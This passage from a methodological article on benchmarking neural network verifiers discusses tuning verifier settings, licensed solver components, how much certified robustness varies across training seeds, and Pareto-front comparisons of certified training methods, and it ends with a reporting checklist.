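Most verifiers have dozens of settings, and tuning them can matter more than a new algorithm. König, van Rijn and Hoos used automatic configuration to build portfolios of solver settings for the verifiers MIPVerify and Venus, which reduced processor time by average factors of up to 4.7 and 10.3 without changing how either tool encodes the problem. Many papers report smaller gains for a new method. For example, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report an average speed-up of 2.3 from verifying similar images together. Their baseline verifies the same images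 one by one, which isolates the effect of their idea better than a comparison with an unrelated tool. If the baseline is another group's verifier at its default settings, a speed-up of two or three times could come entirely from tuning.

*Licensed software.* α,β-CROWN needs the commercial optimiser Gurobi only for certain benchmarks, and its developers say they use an exact optimisation method on smaller networks. Researchers who run it without a Gurobi licence may therefore underestimate its performance on those networks.

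### Variation across training seeds

A comparison that is fair for the networks it includes may not hold for other networks of the same design. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks that differed only in the random seed, which determines such things as the initial weights. They stopped training each one at about 99.4% accuracy on MNIST, then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for up to five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment with images of the Martian surface that may show frost, stopping training at about 84% accuracy.

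| Images | Radius | Mean share proved robust | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The MNIST networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but the share proved robust differed by up to 83 points between the best and worst seeds. Le and Cao also looked at 11 papers on improving certified robustness. The largest improvements in these papers ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none gave a confidence interval.

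This doesn't show that those improvements were luck. Le and Cao used ordinary training and chose radii at which the share proved robust was falling steeply, from 82% to 22% on MNIST as the radius rose by 0.002. At such radii, small differences between networks have a large effect on that share. Networks trained for robustness at a fixed radius might vary much less.

The smaller Mars frost figures may also reflect the limited number of images. If every network had the same 50% chance of passing each image independently, scores on 100 images would still have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Le and Cao split the images in half and checked whether the seeds that scored well on one half also scored well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST, so the differences between those networks were real, but it was as low as 0.31 on the Mars images.

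Seeds matter most for claims about training methods. If the standard deviation across seeds is 10 points, a 5-point difference in means is twice its standard error only with about 32 networks per method. In a comparison of verifiers, every tool runs on the same networks, so a lucky seed doesn't automatically favour one of them. It can still make a benchmark unusually easy or hard, and a ranking based on one network per design may change after retraining.

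### The re-examination of certified training

Certified training usually makes a network easier to verify but less accurate on unaltered images. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue that a single result per method can't show which method handles this trade-off best. If method X reaches 80% ordinary and 60% certified accuracy, and method Y reaches 77% and 63%, neither is better on both measures. But if X reaches 78% and 64% with different settings, Y's apparent advantage in certified accuracy came from tuning.

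They compared Pareto fronts instead. A method's front consists of the settings for which no other setting does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. For each of four methods, they ran three automatic searches of 100 trials each, used fast incomplete verifiers to guide them, and checked the most promising networks with α,β-CROWN.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, SABR gained more than one point in both ordinary and certified accuracy over earlier published results. CROWN-IBP, an older method, gained nearly six points in ordinary accuracy over the best published result. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP gained about two points on both measures. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front, and the differences between them were modest. Some of the progress earlier papers reported at that radius therefore seems to have come from under-tuned baselines.

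The authors acknowledge that the new results also have a weakness, because they followed common practice and chose the settings by performance on the test set. When they chose the settings on separate validation images instead, every front on CIFAR-10 was worse. One would expect this if picking the best of 300 trials also picks lucky ones. The validation images came from the training set, so having less training data may also have contributed.

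Long time limits mattered little for this purpose. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged and reduced verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures give factors of about six and seven. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. Longer limits can still matter when comparing verifiers, because the hardest instances may be the only ones that separate the best tools.

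### A checklist for authors and reviewers

1. Publish each tool's answer and running time on every instance, not only totals.
2. Count proofs, counterexamples, timeouts, memory failures and unsupported networks separately.
3. State how you chose the images, whether you removed misclassified ones, and whether any tool in the comparison helped to filter them.
4. Give the time limit and a cactus plot, and point out where the curves cross.
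5. Give the number of cores, the memory, the graphics card and the numerical precision for each tool.
6. Give each tool's version, settings and licensed components. Tune the baselines as carefully as your own tool, on instances outside the comparison.
7. Include the strongest current verifier and a simple baseline such as PGD with one pass of bound propagation.
8. For claims about a training method or a type of network, train several seeds and report the spread.
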